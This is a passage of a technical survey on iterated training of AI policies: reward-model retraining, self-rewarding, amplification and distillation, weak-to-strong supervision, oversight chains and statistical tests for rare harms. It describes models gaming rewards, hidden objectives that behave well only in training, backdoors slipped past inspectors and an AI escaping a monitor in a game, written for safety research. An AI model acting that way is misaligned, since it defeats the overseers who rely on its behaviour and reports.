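The second choice was how to combine the reward models from different rounds. The researchers tried using only the newest model, averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of the combinations clearly beat the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results from pooled labels.

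The third choice was where to start the policy in each round. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had also become less varied. A compromise was to move each round's starting weights part of the way from the original model toward the latest policy. This method improved steadily and benefited from a larger reward model, but it did not match restarting, and the most badly overoptimized runs did not recover.

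Improvement slowed after three rounds. The average scores from the reward model and the gold model moved closer together, but the score distributions still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point. Retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

The most successful recipe therefore kept the anchor fixed. Each round started from the same model and measured the KL penalty from it, and only the labels carried information from one round to the next.

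### Comparison with the theorem on resets

Huang and colleagues' theory of approximate policy mirror descent favors resetting the reference to the latest policy, but in the experiment, continuing from the latest policy did worst. The two results are compatible because the theorem guarantees a high true reward only if training uses the true reward and that reward never changes.

However, a flawed proxy can't be the whole explanation, because some of the restarted runs also trained on sampled labels and imperfect proxies, and they improved in every round. Continuing instead of restarting must have added another problem.

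Poor coverage is one likely explanation. Suppose the developer trains on the flawed scores for A, B and C until the policy matches the exact solution for β = 0.05. The good response, B, then has a probability of about one in 54 million. Even if the next reward model is perfect, training will almost never sample B and so can't reinforce it. Restarting brings B's probability back to 9%.

When the reward changes, the theoretical guarantee must be applied again with the current policy as the base model. For PPO with resets, the number of updates the guarantee requires grows in proportion to the expected number of samples needed to get a best response from that model. Under the corrected reward, this is about 11 samples for the original model and 54 million for the overoptimized one, so the guarantee requires nearly five million times as many updates when training starts from the overoptimized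 model. Wolf and colleagues did not measure coverage, but the loss of variety they observed fits this explanation.

The flawed proxy probably still mattered. The model in *Scaling Up RL* kept improving through several resets with an equally weak penalty, but its rewards came from automatic checks. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed. A direct test would repeat Wolf and colleagues' continued runs with the gold model as the reward. If those runs succeeded, the learned proxy would be the cause of the original failure.

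Several other differences could have contributed. The theorem relies on a strong penalty and an almost exact solution in every round, whereas the experiment's penalty was very weak and 6,000 steps of PPO may end far from the exact solution. Wolf and colleagues tested continuation only with sampled labels, not pooled ones, so continuing with four times as many labels might have worked better.

A stronger penalty could also help the loop converge. Wolf and colleagues relate iterated RLHF to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later receive. A theorem from that field guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition.

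In the exact solution to the penalized objective, if retraining changes every score by at most s and the reference stays the same, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2s/β). With s = 0.01 and β = 1, the limit is a 2% change. With β = 0.0001, it is a factor of exp(200), which is effectively no limit. A tight trust region therefore keeps small corrections to the reward model from causing large changes in behavior, and it also keeps the policy close to the responses that people have just labeled.

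### When retraining reinforces mistakes

Retraining can make a reward model worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes how a policy's responses affect the next reward model. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed, although the responses it rewards become its next training data. If the policy exploits a mistake in the reward model, most of the new data come from the exploited region, and fitting them can strengthen the mistake. In small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

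In one simulation, the action space had 10 dimensions and the true reward had a single narrow peak. The reward model trained on a buffer of only 50 examples, with five new ones in each of 4,000 rounds. The policy first moved toward the peak, then drifted away.

Their remedy adds a correction to the reward based on how training on a response would change the reward model's score for it. In the simplest version, the correction is

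−(predicted reward − true reward) · (sensitivity of the prediction to the model's weights)²

An overrated response therefore loses reward, and loses more if retraining would change its score a lot. Since the true reward is unknown in practice, a second version of the method instead uses the change in score between two successive reward models. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated, and the method lowers its reward further.

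The researchers tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model over 500 rounds, with another model of the same size supplying the preferences. In each round, the policy generated eight responses and trained on the one with the highest corrected score. A separate model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard iterated training in 63.2% of comparisons, and the practical version beat it in 54.6%. Nearly half of the practical version's comparisons were ties.

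This experiment used a larger policy than Wolf and colleagues did, but it didn't replicate theirs. Every method continued from the latest policy, so the results don't show whether restarting would have done better. The researchers also trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limits what it could learn from new data.

### Labels from the model itself

Human labels are expensive, so some developers have the policy judge its own responses. The reward model is then always up to date, but it may share the policy's mistakes.

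Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for one version of this method. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it, and each round resets the reference to that policy. An exact step then multiplies each probability by exp(log policy(y)/β), which gives

new(y) = policy(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

With β = 1, the step squares every probability and renormalizes. Starting from the first anchor, the ordinary response A rises from 90% to 99%, B falls from 9% to 1%, and C almost disappears. The true reward falls from 0.08 to 0.01 because probability has moved from the better response, B, to A.

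Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They count a round as a failure when the policy gives its most likely response a probability of at most one half, so the guarantee covers consistency but not correctness. Greater consistency could still improve accuracy on problems where the model's most common answer is usually right.

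Similar problems have occurred in experiments with other kinds of self-generated rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model answered questions about the quality of its own solutions, and its answers determined the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but much later in training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write formulaic reasoning that led it to approve wrong solutions. Including known correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the drop in accuracy.

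Self-judging can also fail on tasks with no single right answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verification signal began inserting non-English tokens into stories. A person would notice this immediately, so a few human checks could catch it.

Another remedy is to separate the judge from the policy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One takes the label for a question from the model's answers to a reworded version of it. The other uses a teacher model that also changes over time but is insulated from the current policy. Both made training more stable, and in several settings they matched or exceeded training on correct answers. The tasks were reasoning problems, where agreement between answers is a useful sign of correctness. Agreement is less informative about harms that both the policy and the teacher fail to detect.

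### Restarting or continuing

Restarting makes the most sense when the reward is a learned model and the policy has already begun to exploit it. In the example of A, B and C, keeping the damaged policy leads to a lower true reward. After an exact step with β = 0.5 on the flawed scores, a step with β = 1 on the corrected scores gives a true reward of 0.55. Restarting from the first anchor and taking one step with β = 1/3 on the corrected scores uses the same total optimization and gives 0.67, because training doesn't have to undo the earlier rise in C. The developer should keep the old labels when discarding the policy, since pooling them gave the best results in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

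Continuing from the current policy is more attractive when the reward comes from reliable checks and the policy has gained abilities that took a long time to train. Restarting from the original model would lose those abilities. Continuing may also be reasonable with a learned reward if each round stops before the true reward starts to fall, although Wolf and colleagues did not test this.

The developer can use part of each new batch of human labels to decide which policy to start the next round from. Before the developer trains the next reward model, people compare responses from the latest policy with responses from the policy that started the round. If they prefer the latest policy, and it still gives varied answers, it is a reasonable starting point. If they prefer the earlier one, the developer can go back to the last saved version that people still preferred, or to the original model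 if no such version exists.

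## Using the current policy to help supervise the next one

Asking people to relabel responses works only while they can tell which response is better. A person can compare two short summaries, but comparing two plans for a city's transit system is much harder because their effects may take ten years to appear. For tasks like this, the developer needs a more capable judge, which the current policy can help build.

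Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, designed a training scheme around this idea. A person works on a hard question with several copies of the current policy, and a new policy learns to give the resulting answer directly. The new policy then replaces the current one, and the cycle repeats. The standard for a good answer depends on how the person splits up the question and combines the parts, so there is no fixed reward.

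### Amplification and distillation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the cycle for a human H and a policy X:

1. H receives a question and asks a copy of X a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. After seeing the reply, H asks another, and continues for a set number of subquestions.
3. H writes a final answer.
4. X trains to predict that final answer from the original question alone.

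The first three steps are amplification, which creates a slow but more capable overseer, written Amplify(H, X). The fourth step is distillation. Because a person's time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate H's part and produces most of the training data.

At first X answers at random and is no help to H, who can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by delegating easy ones to X, and X learns the harder answers next. The overseer therefore stays a little ahead of the policy and acts as a moving anchor. The size of each step depends on how much more H can do with a few copies of X than X can do alone, not on a KL limit.

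Suppose a city wants to know which of two transit designs is better. In an early round, the policy learns to answer small questions, such as which design has shorter waits on a particular route. In the next round, H asks about waits, capacity and badly served neighborhoods, and combines the replies to judge which design is more useful. The policy learns to make that judgment in one step. In a later round, H asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each, then chooses between them. H has to make value judgments along the way, such as how much construction disruption a shorter wait is worth. The policy is supposed to learn these judgments along with the facts.

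Distillation makes this practical. With ten subquestions per question and six levels, answering everything from the bottom up would take a million small answers. If the policy has already learned the level below, H needs only ten answers.

Splitting questions can also help with poor coverage. A policy may answer the transit question correctly only once in a million attempts, but usually answer each part correctly. By combining those partial answers, the overseer can produce good answers that the policy would almost never sample.

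A simpler kind of amplification is to ask ten copies the same question and have a person pick the best answer. In the example of responses A, B and C, the good response B has a probability of 9%. At least one of the ten copies gives it 61% of the time, so a person who recognizes B as the best raises its probability to that level in one round and to 99.99% in two. This method doesn't use a reward model, but it still depends on good judgment, because a person who mistakenly prefers C raises its probability from 1% to 10%, then 63%, then nearly 100%.

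### Comparison with AlphaZero

Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to estimate how promising each move is and who will win from each position. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to guide a 1,600-step search through possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone, so the network is trained to predict the move the search selects. This training improves the estimates that guide later searches.

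Here the search is the amplification and the training is the distillation. But AlphaGo Zero also learns from who wins each game, which the rules of Go determine even if both sides play badly. A person combining subanswers has no such outside check. In the comments on the essay, Christiano agrees that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense and more likely to be stable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, illustrated the problem in 2018 with a Go network that plays somewhat better if it runs for longer. A developer could train a second network to reproduce the first one's result after 100 steps, run the second network for another 200 steps, and repeat. If running the original network for longer eventually stops helping, its successors will stop improving too, because nothing outside them indicates which moves are better. Christiano replied that amplification can do no better than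 letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expects that this would produce good enough answers.

Search would be a risky form of amplification outside games. It looks for actions that score well on a given objective, so it would exploit errors in that objective. Christiano hopes that helping a well-intentioned policy think longer would make it more capable without changing what it is trying to do.

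### The safety induction

The argument that every policy in the sequence is safe has three parts:

- The first policy is safe.
- If a policy is safe, a person working with copies of it is also safe.
- If that overseer is safe, the policy trained to match it is safe.

If all three hold exactly, every later policy is safe, however many rounds there are. In practice each can hold only approximately. Suppose each copy fails with probability f, H consults b copies, any one failure ruins the answer, and distillation adds a failure probability of d. The next policy then fails with probability at most

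b · f + d

With b = 10, f equal to one in a million and d = 0, this bound reaches 1 after six rounds, just as it does for a chain of 0.1-quantilizers. Even if the first policy is perfect, so that f starts at zero, the bound still reaches 11% after six rounds if each distillation adds one in a million. Christiano has proposed fixes for random errors, misleading inputs and flawed distillation.

### Errors that multiply

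Christiano proposes addressing random errors by having copies check one another. Three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it considers acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If two good copies can always outvote a bad one, a group of three fails only when at least two copies are bad. When each copy is bad with probability f, the group's failure probability is 3f² − 2f³, so a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%. An overseer that consults ten such groups fails about 0.3% of the time. The improvement compounds, and after three rounds the overseer's failure rate is about 0.0002%.

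If the initial policy fails 5% of the time, the failure rate instead rises to 7%, 13% and 39% over successive rounds. The rate falls only if it starts below about 3.5%. Distillation also adds its own errors each round, so voting can't push the total error rate below what distillation adds.

Real copies won't always recognize a bad proposal. When exactly one copy is bad, let c be the probability that the group chooses its proposal anyway. For small f, the group's failure rate is about 3fc. If the group chooses at random, c = 1/3 and the failure rate is still f, so voting doesn't reduce it. To offset ten consultations, c must be below 1/30, so the good copies must reject the bad proposal at least 97% of the time.

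Copies of the current policy might not be able to rule out a bad answer through voting or discussion. Christiano gives the case of 99 good answers and one bad one, where copies with different good answers can't recognize each other's answers as good. Voting then can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could also dominate the discussion.

### Inputs that mislead every copy

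Voting doesn't help if the copies all fail for the same reason. An argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will probably persuade the other two. Christiano calls an input like this an attack, and his *Universality and Security Amplification* proposes breaking inputs into pieces too simple to contain one.

Suppose a copy fails whenever it reads a certain three-word phrase. The system could show each word to a different copy, so that no copy reads the whole phrase, while another copy works out what the sentence means by asking them questions.

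For this to work in general, each piece must be simpler than the question it came from. Christiano imagines picking questions at random, in a way a well-meaning person might, and defines the complexity of a question Q as

−log(probability of picking Q)

Half the time, the random process picks a larger question and then one of its N subquestions. A subquestion that many larger questions share therefore comes up relatively often. For example, "When did this happen?" is useful for deciding whether an event caused the Great Depression and whether it resulted from the Spanish flu.

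When a question is split into N subquestions, a subquestion counts as simpler than the original if the original accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of the larger questions that lead to that subquestion. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must leave out at least five bits of information about the original. Christiano doubts that this is the right definition, but it gives a condition that someone could analyze.

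The smallest questions must also be safe. Christiano estimates that ten people, each inventing a question every 30 seconds, could test about two million in a year. If they found no attack, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5 in a million such questions are attacks. Deliberately looking for attacks would make the search more efficient. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack, but would not assume this for 10³⁰, and isn't sure where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

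Breaking questions down also makes the system lose some abilities. A fluent translator relies on the whole sentence, but here no copy would see all of it. After enough rounds, the system might not know French and might have to consult a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss if the remaining abilities are enough to rebuild the others from outside information, but whether they are enough is an open question.

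A group of well-behaved copies can also do harm together. One copy might work out what a user wants, and another might search for the action that best satisfies that description. Each request seems reasonable, but together the copies optimize an imperfect objective. In a more extreme case, they run a malicious input as a computer program, one harmless step at a time.

Christiano offered rewards for criticism of the scheme. According to *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai received $5,000 for his points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (a willingness to help people notice and correct mistakes) in small pieces. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for an argument about security amplification, the problem of making a group harder to attack than its members.

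OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) provides some evidence that letting models reason for longer can make them harder to mislead, even without training against attacks, although not in every setting. The models considered the whole input, so the result doesn't show whether splitting inputs would help.

### Copying behavior without the caution behind it

Distillation can produce a policy that gives the overseer's usual answers but lacks the overseer's caution in unusual situations. Suppose the overseer refuses to act in a dangerous situation that arises once in a million questions. A training set of 100,000 questions has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. So the new policy can match the overseer on every training question and still act when the situation arises.

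*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that rewarding acceptable behavior during training guarantees it only on average, and that this guarantee no longer holds if the situations change after training. A model that plans may also learn an objective different from the one that training rewards. It could then behave well during training, where both objectives lead to the same actions, and badly when they lead to different ones.

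In 2018 Christiano described three possible remedies, all of which rely on amplification to keep the overseer more capable than the policy in training. The first is adversarial training, where another model searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe and the policy trains on whatever it finds. Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a million people using the policy at once would find about 20 more within another year.

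The second remedy is verification, which means proving that no input can cause a catastrophe. The proof needs either a precise definition of catastrophe or a slow, trusted model of the overseer to use as its standard. If the developer uses the model, they need a good reason to trust it.

The third is transparency, or inspecting the policy's internal reasoning. Christiano argues that a policy needs intelligence to cause serious harm deliberately, and that training develops only abilities the policy uses on the training data. The parts responsible for such harm should therefore be active during training, when an inspector might find them. But if developers repeatedly train away the problems inspectors find, the only ones left could be those inspectors can't understand. Christiano thought the difficulty of preventing rare catastrophes was one of the most likely reasons this general approach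 to AI safety might fail.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, continues to work on this problem. ARC hopes to use a model's internal structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, then train the model to lower that estimate. The estimate could reveal dangers before they occur in a test. But it would be a proxy, so training could exploit its errors.

### Yudkowsky's objections

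Yudkowsky's main objection in 2018 was that safe parts don't necessarily make a safe whole. He imagined kind people who each carry out one small step of a computation that none of them understands. Because none of them can tell whether the result is harmful, their kindness doesn't affect it. As a test case, he asked how copies that each work for a day and start out knowing only arithmetic could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If the group understands the method but no member does, it is unclear how the members' good intentions could guide its use.

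Christiano agreed that combining safe parts isn't enough to make the whole safe. He argued that danger comes from particular kinds of optimization, so the developer should start with policies that don't perform those kinds and combine the policies without introducing any. He said the remaining disagreement was about whether people can divide intellectual work into small parts, and suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

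Yudkowsky also doubted that training could produce a good enough imitation of a person. Exact imitation would avoid many of the problems of maximizing a reward, which he called the most interesting part of the idea. But imitating a great Go player perfectly can be harder than beating one, so a model capable of exact imitation might already be dangerous. An inexact imitator might lack the person's good intentions. For example, a program that solves a Rubik's Cube might also secretly send out radio signals, and people could easily check the solution but miss the signals.

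Christiano didn't expect exact imitation either. He hoped for an overseer that could examine a less capable policy's reasoning and notice a hidden purpose like this one. He said he would largely give up on the approach if someone convinced him that such oversight was impossible.

Language models have become much better at imitating people since 2018, so a close imitation now seems easier to achieve. But a model that writes like a person in ordinary use may not keep a person's judgment in a strange situation, such as being one of a million copies working on fragments of a question.

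A third dispute was about how much computation would be needed. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier proposal to train a million different predictors and compare them, so that at least one would be honest. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable and thought that even a tenfold one would probably be fatal. He had become pessimistic about that method. The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed also compares many models, so it could be similarly slow.

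Christiano has also emphasized that the scheme maintains safety from one round to the next and doesn't need to make a very powerful system safe all at once. In each round, the best safe system is only slightly less capable than the one in training. Buck Shlegeris, his coauthor on the 2018 paper, guessed that Yudkowsky would find this unconvincing, because training even the first safe policy may take a learning method powerful enough to create hidden goals.

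### Recursive quantilizers

Amplification leaves a person to combine the answers, so that person's skill at dividing up problems may limit the result. Demski's recursive quantilizers let the system also improve the judgment process.

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski assumes that no piece of human feedback and no scoring function is completely reliable. A developer can learn the scoring function from people, but then needs a way to score how well the system learns it, a way to score that, and so on without end. Demski wants one learner to handle all of these levels. What the learner picks up at one level, such as a preference for simple explanations, could then help at the others.

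The first version used bundles, each containing an answer, a scoring function, a safe distribution and a value of q. A quantilizer took its scoring function from one bundle, its safe distribution from a second and its q from a third, then produced a new bundle. But people had no good way to correct the starting distributions and have the system apply those corrections elsewhere.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* presents the revised version, which is the proposal discussed earlier. A quantilizer selects whole question-answering systems, and two of them supply the scoring function and safe distribution for the next round. Quantilizing is the amplification step. In the distillation step, a faster model learns to reproduce the distribution of selected systems, and the developer draws the next two systems from that model.

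The two systems are separate samples, so neither has to score itself. Both the anchor and the measure of quality change each round, whereas the methods in earlier sections changed at most the reference policy and the reward model.

Human feedback always determines the first round, where it is taken literally. It can be interpreted more carefully in later rounds. For example, if people label answers less accurately just before lunch, a later scoring function could give labels from that time less weight. People can also give feedback on how a system reached an answer by marking individual steps of reasoning as acceptable or bad.

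This flexibility creates a risk that the system will reinterpret feedback until it ignores people. If it goes through too many rounds before it has learned enough, it may become confident that human corrections are mistaken. Demski therefore suggests restarting with all the feedback so far, especially in the early stages. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by restarting, though in a much simpler setting. Repeated quantilizing also weakens the original bound on risk, and Demski came to suspect that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

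Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that people can give good feedback at arbitrarily high levels. Someone may see at once that a particular answer is bad, yet miss the same problem when judging a general rule for evaluating rules. Shah also argues that people need to give feedback as they see what the system does, rather than all at the start. Demski agrees that the process should be interactive.

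Demski says the system has to be able to use feedback at any level, but people don't have to supply it at every level. The system could generalize from the levels they do cover. Shah asked whether a version limited to five levels would be enough if people could give no useful feedback at the sixth, and he couldn't see how the generalization would work without concrete examples.

They also disagree about whether training needs such a complex way of interpreting feedback. A common simple model assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Demski points out that a powerful system using this model would infer that the most common choice is the best, even when most people make the same mistake. Shah agrees, but would use simple models while they work and replace them as systems become more capable.

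### Tests on algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on five tasks with known answers, such as finding the shortest path through a network. They used a program instead of a human to split questions into parts.

In one task, the policy was given a rule that rearranges 64 items and had to find where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. To find the result of 32 applications, the overseer asks the policy where the item goes after 16, then asks again starting from that position. The overseer can work out two or three applications without help. Once the policy learns those, the overseer can use it to work out up to seven, then 15, 31 and 63 as the policy learns each longer range.

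Policies trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as policies trained directly on the correct answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, but took about twice as much computation per question.

Accuracy fell slightly with each level, because the overseer needed several correct subanswers to get one answer right. If the policy were 99% accurate at the lowest level and every mistake carried through, accuracy at the fifth level would be 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. Continued training can correct many of these mistakes. The experimenters also consulted a running average of recent policies, similar to the averaged anchors used in reinforcement learning, because early tests suggested that this made training more stable.

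The tasks came with perfect rules for splitting questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can divide up real problems. It also measured accuracy, so it tested whether amplification makes a policy more capable but not whether it keeps the policy safe.

### Weaker models teaching stronger ones

More recent experiments cover a harder case, in which the supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. *Trust Functions* (2026) used strategy games and a chain of teachers and students that ran from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a 14-billion-parameter one. At each link, the student trained on the teacher's labels that a learned filter had marked as trustworthy.

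The final model did better than one trained directly by the weakest teacher and one trained only by the 8-billion-parameter teacher just below it. It also beat a chain without the filter and a model trained on the same number of correct labels. The filter's advantage grew along the chain, so here the gains compounded faster than the errors. But these teachers' mistakes were unintentional, and a teacher trying to mislead its student might choose labels that the filter accepts.

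The other approaches resemble parts of Christiano's scheme. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines several weak models token by token, which gave the stronger student better supervision on both familiar and new kinds of data. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weak models point out problems in the stronger model's attempts instead of solving the task or judging the final answer. Finding one flaw in a proof, for example, can be easier than writing the proof or confirming that all of it is correct. The stronger model improved on both reasoning and alignment benchmarks during training.

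### Chains of oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play overseers and adversaries in four games to estimate how often a chain would succeed against models that try to defeat it. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge hears two debaters argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

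They rated each model with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Each model had a general score and separate scores as overseer and adversary in each game. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The whole chain succeeds only if every step does:

chance of success = product over all steps of 1 / [1 + 10^((adversary − overseer)/400)]

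Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's skill as overseer or adversary. If the gap is split into n equal steps, the adversary is 800/n points more capable than the overseer at each step. The game itself may also favor the overseer.

| Number of steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | No advantage |
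|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23% | 0.008% |

Smaller steps help if the overseer would usually win against an equally capable adversary. But each extra step is another chance to fail, so beyond a certain number of steps the overall success rate falls. If the overseer has no advantage, dividing the gap into steps only lowers the overall success rate.

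For a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that the best number of steps gives success rates of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates fall as the gap grows.

In the games Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better, while stronger adversaries did about the same as weaker ones. In Backdoor Code, adversaries gained more from greater ability than inspectors did, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

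These estimates multiply results from single steps, as if each step were independent. In a real chain, an overseer that misses a problem might train a successor that misses the same kind of problem, or a later overseer might catch what an earlier one missed. The models were also following instructions to act as adversaries, and a model that deceives without being told to might behave differently.

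Each inspector and monitor in these games was also a single model working alone. Amplification would let it consult several copies of itself, which could give it the kind of advantage shown in the table's middle column. Testing this would require running the same games with amplified overseers and training each new overseer on the previous one's judgments.

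## Testing a new policy before it becomes the anchor

Once a policy becomes the anchor, the next round of training penalizes departures from its bad habits as well as its good ones, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which candidates to accept. The theorems about single updates depend on conditions that real training rarely meets, but a test measures the finished policy, however the developer produced it.

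### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. The developer trains a candidate policy on part of the data and uses the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average return. The procedure for computing a 95% bound gives a value below the true average at least 95% of the time. The candidate replaces the current policy only if the bound is higher than the current policy's return.

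Suppose the current policy completes 70% of tasks and a candidate completes 730 out of 1,000. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points. If the average is roughly normally distributed, the lower bound is 1.64 standard errors below the result, or 70.7%, and the candidate passes. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume a normal distribution, only independent trials with scores between 0 and 1. It subtracts √(log 20/2,000), or 3.9 points, which gives a bound of 69.1%, and the candidate fails.

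*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) distinguishes "safe" from "semi-safe" algorithms. An algorithm is safe if the chance that it proposes a policy below a set level of performance is at most δ. It is semi-safe if that guarantee relies on one false but reasonable assumption, such as a normal distribution. Semi-safe tests accept more good candidates with the same amount of data, but their error rate can exceed δ.

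Each additional candidate tested adds another chance for one to pass by luck. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) accounts for this by dividing the permitted error among the candidates. With ten candidates, each needs a 99.5% lower bound, which is 2.58 standard errors below its result. The candidate in the example would then have a lower bound of 69.4% and fail, even under the normal assumption.

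The same problem arises across rounds. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), each accepted policy becomes the one the next candidate has to beat. Over many rounds, some acceptances will be mistakes unless the permitted error shrinks, as it does in Wu and colleagues' method.

### Testing from old records

High-confidence policy improvement can test a candidate policy before anyone runs it. The developer multiplies each return recorded under the old policy by a weight, which is the candidate's probability of taking the recorded actions divided by the old policy's. The average of the weighted returns estimates how well the candidate would do. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) describes the usual first step, rescaling returns so that the worst possible return is 0 and the best is 1.

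The rescaling can help detect harms that the records don't contain. Suppose the old policy causes a disaster once in a billion tasks, the candidate causes one in 1% of tasks, and the two behave identically otherwise. A million records from the old policy will almost certainly include no disaster. But each recorded task gets a weight of 0.99, because the candidate is slightly less likely to produce the harmless behavior in the records. If a disaster scores 0 and everything else scores 1, the estimate is correctly 0.99. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights to reduce noise, would give 1.00 and miss the disasters. With real data, noise in the weights can easily hide a 1% difference under either method.

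A trust region reduces the number of records this kind of test needs by limiting their weights. If no record's weight can exceed 10, the weighted returns range from 0 to 10. The developer must then subtract ten times as much as before under Hoeffding's inequality, or collect 100 times as many records for the same precision. Without a limit on the weights, the inequality gives no bound. Weights for long responses from a language model can be enormous, so its developer will usually do better to run the candidate in an isolated environment.

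The developer can also test mixtures of the new policy and the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), the first version of the SPIBB paper, describes blending the two in steps of 10% and choosing the blend with the highest lower bound. A blend closer to the baseline gains less but has less extreme weights, so it may pass the test when the new policy alone would not. The paper compared SPIBB with this method only at confidence levels of 10% or zero, which gives little evidence of how the test performs at 95%.

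### How many clean trials rare harm requires

Rare harms barely affect an average score, so the developer has to count them separately. If a policy causes harm with probability p on each trial, it gets through n independent trials without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−pn). To conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the true rate is no higher than p, the developer needs

n ≥ log(1/δ)/p

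clean trials. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, this is log 20 · 10,000, or about 30,000.

Now suppose the developer plans ten steps and wants the ten policies' rates to add up to no more than 1 in 10,000, again with 95% confidence. Each policy's limit becomes 1 in 100,000, and each test may be wrong only 0.5% of the time. Each step then needs ln(200) × 100,000, or about 530,000, clean trials.

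| Steps | Limit on each policy | Confidence in each test | Clean trials per step | Clean trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 530,000 | 5.3 million |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 7.6 million | 760 million |

Dividing the same improvement into ten times as many steps takes more than 100 times as many trials in total.

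Acceptable policies will often fail this test. A candidate that causes harm once in a million tasks has a tenth of the harm rate allowed for ten steps, but only a 59% chance of completing 530,000 trials without causing harm. To have a 90% chance, it must cause harm less than about once in 5 million tasks. If the developer fixes a failure and tests again, the repaired policy is a new candidate that needs fresh trials, and the extra attempt uses up some of the permitted error.

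A limit on probability ratios can replace some of this testing. About 3 million trials of the first anchor without harm would show, with 95% confidence, that it causes harm at most once in a million tasks. If no later policy can make any outcome more than ten times as likely as the first anchor does, every later policy causes harm at most once in 100,000 tasks. But the developer must be sure that the limit holds for rare outcomes, and sampling can't confirm that.

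The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the graders notice every harm. If they miss half the harms, the developer needs twice as many trials. Even a policy that meets the limit of 1 in 100,000 may cause ten harms in a million tasks, which would be unacceptable if each harm were a catastrophe.

### Enlarging the allowed region where evidence supports it

Trials can also determine where a new policy may act. The developer begins with a small region known to be safe and extends it only as far as the results justify. SPIBB does this using records of past actions, while other methods collect new data as they extend the region.

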